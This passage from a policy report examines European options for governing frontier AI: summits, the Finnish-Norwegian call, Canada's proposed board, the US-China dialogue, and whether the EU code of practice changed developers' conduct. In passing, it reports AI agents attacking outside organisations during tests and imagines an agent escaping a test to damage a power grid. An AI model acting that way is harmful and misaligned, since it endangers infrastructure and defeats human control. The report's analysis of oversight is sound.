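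Leicht also objects that the Conjecture and ControlAI plan leaves the coalition no good way to de-escalate. If Washington ignored the threat, the coalition would have to attack the infrastructure of a country that many of its members rely on for defence, or back down and lose its credibility. Export restrictions can start mild and end after a deal, but sabotage is much harder to undo, and Washington could treat it as an act of war.

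### Which proposals could work in time

Many forecasters expect AI to become far more capable within a few years, so an asset that arrives in the late 2030s may be of little use. Vestager thinks Europe has three to five years to act, according to *Margrethe Vestager slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, gives Europe only 12 to 18 months to speed up its use of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. Both deadlines are imprecise and come from people trying to get governments to act.

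Hiring could start to help within a year. Safety research takes longer and may produce nothing useful, but it can begin with existing models. ASML is already indispensable, and a competitor would probably need many years to match its best machines, but Europe lacks agreement on when to use this advantage. Tying data or factories to the code would probably need new legislation, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The 2030 target for computing power falls within Vestager's window only if construction begins almost immediately.

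A public laboratory would take the longest to set up. CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first ran it in 2008. An AI laboratory could move faster by renting chips, but governments would first have to agree on its budget, its location and who controls it. Dada, who supports European attempts to build frontier models, warns that they will take years and may still fail. The laboratory makes most sense if AI progress slows enough for Europe to catch up. CFG itself lists the laboratory under long-term positioning and expert hiring under immediate actions.

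## Europe as a broker or third pole between the United States and China

Diplomacy costs far less than a frontier laboratory, and Europe can start on it immediately. An international agreement could also cover models never sold in the EU, which the AI Act barely regulates. But nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement will do little unless the US and Chinese governments accept it.

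Europe could act as a broker and try to help the United States and China reach a deal they would struggle to reach by themselves. Or it could act as a third pole, gathering other states around its own position until the group is too large for either power to ignore.

### What each role requires

A broker needs the United States and China to trust it and let it into their talks. It also needs something to offer, such as a meeting place, technical expertise or inspectors. A third pole can do without the two countries' trust at first, but its members have to stay united, and it has to offer them enough to make joining worthwhile. Eventually, it also needs a seat at talks with the United States and China.

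The EU's most relevant experience as a broker is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Its foreign policy chiefs coordinated the negotiations between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China. The EU could offer to lift its own oil embargo. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checked that Iran complied. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and European governments could not change his mind, make up for the American sanctions that followed, or hold the deal together.

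Brokering a deal on AI would be harder. The EU regulates American developers, has joined the American-led chip alliance Pax Silica, and since 2019 has officially described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. Beijing can reasonably see it as an American ally, and Washington can reasonably see it as a regulator seeking to constrain American companies. The roles of broker and third pole also conflict, because every state Europe recruits to support stricter rules makes it look less impartial to the White House, which opposes such rules.

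The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a partly encouraging precedent for a third pole. Canada and Norway helped lead the effort, 122 states signed, and the trade in mines nearly ended even though the United States, China and Russia stayed out. But Finland left the treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. An AI treaty without the great powers would start out weaker, because almost all frontier AI developers would be outside it.

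### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain, which had already left the EU, came closest to acting as a broker. In November 2023 it held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) reports that 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration to promote safe and responsible AI. Britain and the United States also set up the first AI safety institutes, and Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The declaration showed that a European host could get both powers to endorse the same text on frontier risk, though it did not oblige anyone to change a model.

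At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU pledged to create safety institutes and connect them in a network. The EU gave the role of its safety institute to the AI Office. China attended but did not join the pledge. Two Chinese companies, however, joined other developers in committing to identify and limit risks and to publish frameworks stating which risks they would not accept. The EU's code of practice later required something similar of its signatories. The idea of such frameworks predated the summit, but Seoul helped make it normal before the EU gave it legal weight.

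The Paris summit of February 2025 went much worse for safety. President Emmanuel Macron widened the agenda to jobs, culture and investment, and announced €109 billion in private funding for AI infrastructure in France. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused to endorse it.

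The American and British refusals had nearly opposite explanations. Torchio reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental harm and a role for the United Nations. Olson reports in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Olson thought the statement did almost nothing for safety, whereas the earlier summits had secured specific promises from companies to test their systems. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also covers only civil uses of AI, and so omits the military uses that two rival powers have most reason to discuss.

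The Paris summit is fair evidence against the EU as a broker. The EU and China endorsed a text that the United States rejected, and France had made the text so broad that it offered little to governments worried about frontier models. Torchio still saw the AI summits as the best hope for international coordination, but argued that Europe would keep its influence only if it also enforced its own laws.

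The series continued in New Delhi in February 2026. But by autumn, AI agents had attacked outside organisations during tests, and the governments most worried about frontier models were putting their effort into new initiatives.

### Von der Leyen's partners

Von der Leyen turned first to the United States, offering it a transatlantic partnership on AI in June 2026 at the Évian summit of the G7 (a group of seven rich democracies, whose meetings the EU also attends). Such a partnership would ally Europe with one of the two rivals and, if anything, make it less useful as a go-between with China.

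In her September speech, von der Leyen promised closer work on safety with Canada, Britain and other "like-minded countries", according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The work would cover model evaluation, early warnings and AI security, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Her promise presents Europe as a third pole. Governments that already agree can build shared tests quickly, but Europe most needs to persuade governments outside that group.

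### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were European, but others came from Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

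The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capability levels.

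The request to companies adds little to what the AI Act already requires. It is also slightly odd, because only a government can turn a company's promise to test its models into a requirement. The institution would be the main new element. But the call is not binding, and it does not create an agency, define the capability levels or establish a testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

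It does not ask for slower development either, although von der Leyen had backed that five days earlier. Dropping the demand probably helped attract signatures, but it also means the leaders who signed have not agreed on what to do if a model passes every test and still seems to be arriving too fast.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is an attractive model because it sends inspectors into countries that distrust one another, but the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises have accepted some inspections voluntarily. Under the same rules, an AI agency would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya, while inspections of American and Chinese laboratories would be voluntary.

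Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but a model's parameters are harder to track because anyone who has them can copy them in hours. The nearest equivalent to uranium would be the large data centres and specialised chips that developers need for training. Inspectors could count these, but they would still have to find out what the chips were computing.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and neither did Italy and Poland, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which cites Politico. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were among the first signatories. Von der Leyen also signed, but her signature does not commit the other nineteen, and the Commission would need the Council's permission to negotiate a treaty for the EU. To act as a third pole, Europe first has to hold its own members together,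 and it had not done so.

Stubb told Politico that guardrails would serve both China and the United States. He preferred a UN body but wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the idea just because of its UN label. Trump rejected it anyway, telling the General Assembly the next day that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

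Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, responded a week later that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement and enforce its own rules in the meantime. According to mitk.am, she told a Brussels conference that the US government feared international rules would hinder innovation, but said good regulation helps innovation by giving people confidence in the technology. She also wanted national AI safety bodies to work together more closely, which doesn't require a treaty.

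Some critics think the call distracts from laws that governments could use now. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, warned that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the recklessness, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right about the delay, but the EU can enforce the AI Act while it negotiates, and no European law gives officials access to a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

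Nicolas Moës, director of the think tank The Future Society, said that no government can regulate frontier AI alone. He added that governments would have to back their words with money and diplomatic effort, according to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In a September 2026 interview, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney proposed a different model, a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He has in mind something like the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

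The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States, China and the EU. Its members agree on standards, such as how large a cushion against losses the biggest banks should have, and then write them into their own laws. They review one another's progress, but the board cannot fine a bank or force a country to comply. A similar board for AI might be easier for the United States to accept than a UN agency with inspectors, because American officials would keep control of American companies.

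Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, seems to want something stronger. According to Narcity, he said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they work as intended. The Financial Stability Board does not examine individual banks. To test models itself, the new board would need staff, computing power and access to trade secrets. It could begin sooner if it left testing to existing bodies such as the AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute, but its conclusions would be limited by the access those bodies get.

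The board does not yet exist, so nobody has signed up to it. Solomon discussed it with his G7 counterparts in September. On 3 December, days after an attack on Canadian government systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, he said the board had become more urgent. But he did not answer directly when reporters asked whether it would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to support the board in an open letter that November, Uuk reports.

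Canada has some of what a broker needs. It has respected researchers, and with Germany it is investing up to $300 million in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, to develop AI meant to be trustworthy by design. But its relations with Washington are poor, and it had pulled out of trade talks with the United States that August. Solomon avoided saying that Canada was leading the international effort and pointed to its domestic legislation instead.

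### The Paris Call and the November push

Macron convened governments and AI companies in Paris and by video on 9 November 2026. The roughly 50 participants included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

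The participants agreed to develop a common way of evaluating advanced models, focusing especially on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would build on the network of institutes that governments planned in Seoul and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models and have ways to shut the models down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

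Much of this resembles what signatories of the EU's code already do for the AI Office. The public repository would go further, because developers give the AI Office their model reports in confidence, and so would liability across borders, if governments agreed on it. But the French communiqué has no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, which leaves them plenty of room to interpret a common framework differently.

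The attendance was more promising than the text. The American treasury secretary took part, seven weeks after Trump's speech at the UN. Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But attending required little of Washington and does not show that it accepts international oversight. ABC Color's list of participants includes no Chinese official. France brought American companies and an American minister to the meeting, which is useful for building a third pole but isn't brokering between the two powers.

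A week later, the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026) reported that Brussels saw a better chance of a global deal after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen hoped to discuss AI governance with the new Congress but expected it to take time, according to Uuk's summary of the article. Congress can fund testing or pass safety laws, but the president negotiates treaties and ratifying one takes two-thirds of the Senate, so the change of majority helps less than it might seem.

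Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Each forum has a drawback. China does not belong to the G7, and the United States is due to chair it in 2027. The G20 includes both powers but works by consensus. Everyone has a seat at the UN, but Trump has rejected a UN-led system.

Støre favours the G7 and the G20 because they are more focused than the UN, according to DCNews. The G20 looks the most promising for 2027, because Britain will chair it and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI high on the agenda. Europe would then have a chair with expertise in testing AI, though Britain does not answer to the EU. Britain has also agreed to work with Norway on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

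### What Washington and Beijing agreed without Europe

While European leaders were collecting signatures in New York, the United States and China were preparing for direct talks. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whereas China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

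An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could matter a great deal if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test in California and started damaging a Chinese power grid. American officials could tell Beijing within minutes that the damage was not a military attack and explain how to stop the agent. A European broker would only slow this exchange. But an incident channel does not limit what laboratories build, and it helps only if the developer has noticed the escape and told its government.

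The two powers had also taken some earlier steps by themselves. They held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, though Switzerland took no part. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Europe's line to Beijing

The EU does not appear to have an AI incident channel of its own with China. The two sides have discussed AI in their High-Level Digital Dialogue, which met in Beijing in September 2023. This broad forum also covers data flows and the safety of products sold online, so it is poorly suited to an emergency. In the European Parliament in October 2026, Michael McNamara pleaded for talks with China, which suggests that at least some European lawmakers find the existing contacts inadequate.

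China's leaders use some of the same language as Europe's. Xi has called for humans to keep control of AI, according to 72news.ru's *ЕК и 20 стран приняли декларацию о контроле над ИИ*, and the Finnish and Norwegian call contains almost the same demand. China did not sign the call, so shared language seems to be a poor guide to what Beijing will join.

Chinese officials mostly speak about Europe's role in general terms. They regularly praise European "strategic autonomy", meaning independence from Washington, but that is different from asking Europe to mediate. China also plans to lead its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. European countries may be more valuable to Beijing as members of that organisation than as brokers with the Americans. Europe would also be competing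 with the organisation for the support of countries such as Kenya and South Africa.

### Whether talks between two powers are enough

There is a good case for leaving frontier AI safety to Washington and Beijing. They have authority over nearly all frontier AI companies, and two governments can agree faster than twenty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main limits on nuclear missiles without a European mediator. Under a 1987 treaty, they also inspected each other's missile sites.

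AI is more awkward to inspect than missiles because an inspector with full access to a model's parameters could steal the model, while counting missiles reveals little about how to build one. The United States and China are therefore unlikely to give each other's inspectors that access. Inspectors from elsewhere could examine the model and report only whether its developer had kept to the agreement.

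A simple invented example shows when this would matter. Suppose both powers promise not to let AI systems design their successors without human approval. Each gains 10 if both keep the promise. A power that cheats undetected gains 14, because it pulls ahead, but one that gets caught gains nothing, because the other abandons the deal. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth

14 × (1 − p)

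on average. That is less than 10 only if p is above about 29%. If each power's spies would catch the other 20% of the time, cheating is worth 11.2 and the deal fails. Outside inspectors who raised the chance to 50% would reduce that to 7 and save the deal. But if the spies already caught 40% of cheating, the deal would hold without inspectors.

Nobody knows the real chance of detecting a forbidden training run. It could plausibly be low, because satellites can show a data centre and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. This strengthens the case for inspectors.

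The EU's advantage as a tester of American and Chinese AI models is legal. The AI Office can already demand access to models from both countries that are sold in the EU, so it could run the same tests on both. But Singapore or Switzerland might look more neutral, and Europe has few evaluators to spare. The AI Office would also have to protect the companies' secrets, and it might never get access to models that developers keep in-house. Even so, a few years of competent, discreet testing would do more to earn both powers' trust than another declaration.

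Other countries also have reasons to want a place in the agreement. If an American AI agent attacks a hospital in Lyon, France will get no warning from a hotline between Washington and Beijing. A developer could also move a training run to a data centre in a country outside the agreement. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres, so its signature on the Finnish and Norwegian call is more useful than the country's size suggests.

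An AI agreement between the United States and China can admit other countries later. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before other states joined in 1968, and the countries without nuclear weapons bargained for help with civilian nuclear power in return. If an AI agreement follows the same course, Europe will have most influence when the two powers need other countries to accept it. Europe could then ask for incident warnings and a role in testing, and would be better able to insist on them if most of its member states had agreed on those demands beforehand.

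## Whether AI companies have changed their conduct because of EU rules

No treaty yet imposes obligations on frontier developers, but EU law has imposed them since August 2025. If the Brussels effect works for AI safety, there should be evidence of it in what developers have done since then and in the laws other governments have passed.

The effect of EU rules on AI companies' conduct is hard to isolate. Most large developers had safety policies before the EU's code of practice existed, and California's SB 53, which requires many of the same things, took effect on 1 January 2026. The code therefore applied for only five months without an American law on frontier AI alongside it, and for the last three of those months companies knew California's law was coming.

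### Who signed the code, and why

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 that accepted all three chapters. Both counts include the large American companies Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and Mistral also signed. Many of the others are small European firms that build nothing near the frontier. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

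The signatories' reasons were mostly practical. OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Anthropic said the safety frameworks the code requires build on its own policy, which is a good reason to sign but also suggests it had little to change.

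xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The choice suggests that xAI expected the safety chapter to cost it less than the copyright one.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). A year later, Meta had still not signed and xAI had not added the other chapters, according to Soares.

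One comparison of signatories with other developers, in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found little meaningful difference. It covered 39 models, 18 of them from four signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories published more overall, but nearly all of their advantage was in documents about how customers may use the models, which commercial sellers need anyway. They were no more open about training data or computing costs.

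Comparing signatories with non-signatories is a weak test of the code, because most of the documentation it requires goes to the AI Office or to business customers rather than the public. The groups also differ in other ways, such as the non-signatories including more laboratories that publish open-weight models. A better test would score the same companies before and after July 2025. Even then, Meta would be an imperfect control, because the AI Act binds it whether or not it signs the code.

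### What developers did before and after the code

Companies' safety frameworks came before the EU code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the earliest to September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and all twelve had released at least a draft by spring 2025, before the Commission published the final code. The twelve include Meta, which rejected the code, but not Mistral, which signed it. Mistral may have sent a framework to the AI Office privately, since the code requires signatories to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

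Much of the code's content also came from the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study by Oxford University researchers, compared a draft of the code's safety section with developers' existing documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. It did not check whether the companies did what the passages described. Another review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), notes that legislation uses companies' safety frameworks as a source, so similarity between a company's policy and the code is often evidence that the policy influenced the code.

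The code could still have changed companies' conduct by making them keep their earlier promises. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one study found that developers had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model parameters from theft. Better protection under a European rule should also help people outside Europe. But companies reveal little about their security, so an improvement since 2025 could easily have gone unnoticed.

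xAI is the most suggestive case of a signatory changing course. It published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a revised one within three months and missed its own deadline. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and safeguards. It agreed to sign the safety chapter on 31 July, and in August it published both a finished framework and a card for Grok 4. The timing fits an effect of the code, but researchers at rival laboratories had also criticised xAI in public that July. Internal messages about why the documents appeared when they did would settle the matter. Without them, the code is a plausible cause of the timing, and a less plausible cause of the framework's existence, since xAI had promised one at Seoul.

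Companies also published reports on their models before the code existed, as OpenAI did at length for GPT-4 in March 2023. But the reports that signatories send the AI Office before releasing a model would almost certainly not exist without EU law, and they give officials information they would otherwise lack. Because these reports are mostly confidential, outsiders can't tell whether writing them has led any company to change a model.

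Outside evaluation was poor before the code. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Google DeepMind was paying outside evaluators who chose their own methods, but its own staff then rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. xAI said in a survey that it had commissioned outside tests.

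American arrangements could explain these practices just as well. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to let a US government body test their models before release, and CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar ones in 2026. The time evaluators get with a model before release could help to separate the causes. The code recommends at least twenty working days, as METR (2026) notes in a comparison of frontier laws, while the American state laws set no such period. If evaluators used to get one week and now get four, the code would be the likely reason, but developers don't routinely publish those figures.

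Incident reporting is probably the code's most distinctive addition. The Seoul commitments did not oblige companies to report incidents to a regulator within days. The legal basis for the code's requirement is shaky, however. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, the finished products, not the models inside them. The Commission's guidelines and the code extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, but neither is binding law. The clearest evidence of an effect would be any reports that developers sent to the AI Office in late 2025, before California required such reports.

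### Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the published frameworks, implied that the company would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep their risks at an acceptable level. On 24 February 2026, half a year after signing the code, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops this promise.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of nonbinding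 safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become less interested in safety, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

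On paper, the code preserves something close to what Anthropic gave up. A signatory that finds a model's risk unacceptable may not simply carry on, and Anthropic is still a signatory. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations. The code requires signatories to assess all three risks. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. That document exists because of regulation, but Anthropic probably published it more because of California, which requires large developers to publish a framework, than because of EU rules.

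EU law may have kept the rewrite from reducing what Anthropic has to assess, but it did not prevent the rewrite itself, which came before the Commission could fine anyone. The code's version of the pause is only as strict as the limit each signatory sets for itself.

Anthropic, the company that came closest to promising a pause, does not seem to have expected the EU to impose one on its main competitors. By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the same safety chapter of the EU code as Anthropic. If Anthropic had expected the chapter to restrain them when a model was too dangerous, it would have had less reason to fear that a pause would leave it behind. Yet its explanation mentions the code only as one of the laws that its policy helped to inspire. Part of its worry was about Meta and the Chinese developers, which had not signed.

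Anthropic kept the protections it already had against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, but the code need not be the reason. Anthropic had activated them in May 2025, two months before the code was final, and found the burden reasonable. European rules are more likely to have influenced the new risk reports. Williams and Freund say the reports' contents seem broadly consistent with what the code and SB 53 require companies to tell regulators. Once a company has to write most of a report for officials, publishing a version of it takes little extra work.

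Regulation may also have encouraged the retreat. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and the code commits signatories to carrying theirs out. This gives companies a reason to promise less in documents with legal consequences and to state their ambitions elsewhere. This explanation is speculation, because Anthropic does not give it as a reason. Comparing the frameworks Anthropic gave the AI Office before and after February 2026 would show whether its legal commitments shrank along with its voluntary ones.

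### Products that came to Europe late or not at all

Europeans have had to wait for several AI products. Apple kept Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. OpenAI launched Sora, its video generator, in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU almost three months later.

In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. At the time, it was in a dispute with Ireland's privacy regulator over training AI on users' posts. The licence for those models excluded companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others built with them.

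These cases fit the prediction that developers will treat Europe separately when a rule concerns release or features. But they are very little evidence about the effect of the frontier safety rules, because they all began before those rules applied and the known disputes were over privacy and competition.

Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. A few days before restoring it, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI may have already planned this, but one would expect such an easy change to spread beyond Italy.

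One could test whether the AI Act keeps frontier models out of Europe by comparing the gap between American and European release dates before and after August 2025. The comparison would have to allow for other causes of delay, such as a shortage of chips to serve new customers. An unchanged gap would mean that the rules are not keeping models away, but it would not show that they make the models safer.

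### How American state laws compare with the code

The three American state laws are the obvious place to check whether other governments have copied the EU's frontier rules. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws mainly on METR's comparison of the laws.

| Duty | EU code | California's SB 53 | Where New York and Illinois differ from California |
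|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Normally above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26; most duties need revenue over $500 million | No difference |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only if needed | Public, and binding on the company | New York wants more detail; Illinois' duty starts in 2028 |
| Report on a new model | Goes to the AI Office before EU release | Public, no later than release | No major difference |
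| Unacceptable risk | Company may not simply proceed | Company explains how it decides | No major difference |
| Outside checks | Independent experts test the model, with exceptions | Company says how far it used them | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Internal use | Framework covers models in development | Risk summaries go to the state every three months | No major difference |
| Security | Company must set and meet a goal for stopping thieves | Company describes its practices and must follow them | No major difference |
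| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours in place of 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; EU law adds protection | Protects staff who work on risk | New York's act has no such section; Illinois adds ways to report |

CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incidents, but METR's comparison is more recent and cites the relevant section of the act.

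The EU and state laws all require developers to document how they handle catastrophic risk and to report incidents, but the EU rules cover more models and also count large-scale manipulation as a risk. The state laws treat a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The California law is stricter than the EU code about requiring companies to publish their frameworks, and clearer about internal use.

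Illinois' audits are the closest match to the code's requirement for independent scrutiny, but an Illinois auditor will examine whether the company wrote a framework and followed it, whereas the code's outside evaluators test what the model can do. A company that followed its framework could therefore pass the audit even if its model was dangerous.

### Whether American legislators drew on the code

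The documented sources of California's SB 53 are mostly American. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that the bill was meant to implement the recommendations of a state working group. Governor Gavin Newsom had set up the group after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in September 2024. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said that SB 53 turned companies' voluntary commitments into law so that all companies would compete on equal terms. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an order that President Biden signed in October 2023.

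The timing also suggests that California did not copy the code. Its legislature passed SB 1047 before the code's drafters began work, so it evidently did not need a European example to want a frontier AI law. Legislators could also easily have recognised European rules in SB 53 but did not. The law allows a state agency to designate federal laws and guidance that meet certain conditions, but the committee's summary of that power mentions no foreign ones.

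CSIS thinks the similarities probably come from "coevolution", in which the same people and companies shaped several laws at once, rather than from a Brussels effect. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was a vice-chair for the code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the California working group's report.

This account fits the dates, but it does not rule out some European influence. Someone who negotiates a clause in Brussels can take the idea to Sacramento without citing it. Drafts of the code were public before the California report appeared in June 2025. Emails between legislative staff, or a clause that appeared in a draft of the code before any company or American bill used it, would be good evidence of borrowing.

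The fight over outside checks also goes against Bradford's expectation that companies already following a strict EU rule will want it at home too. Companies have to bring in outside evaluators for Europe, but this did not make the industry want such checks in America. Although Anthropic supported SB 53, industry groups opposed the bill or asked for changes, and its sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York removed a similar audit requirement from its bill.

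According to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on the New York and California laws. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the bill's audits to those in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, but the resemblance is not evidence that anyone in Illinois consulted it. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that seven other states had introduced similar bills using language from the California and New York laws. California appears to have far more influence on these states than the EU does.

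Leicht doubts that the code adds enough to SB 53 to justify the effort that went into it. Its main additions are outside testing of the model and the duty not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, and both depend on enforcement. The code could also serve as a backup to state laws such as SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them. If the administration succeeds, EU law might be the main binding safety rule left for American developers.

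### South Korea's AI law

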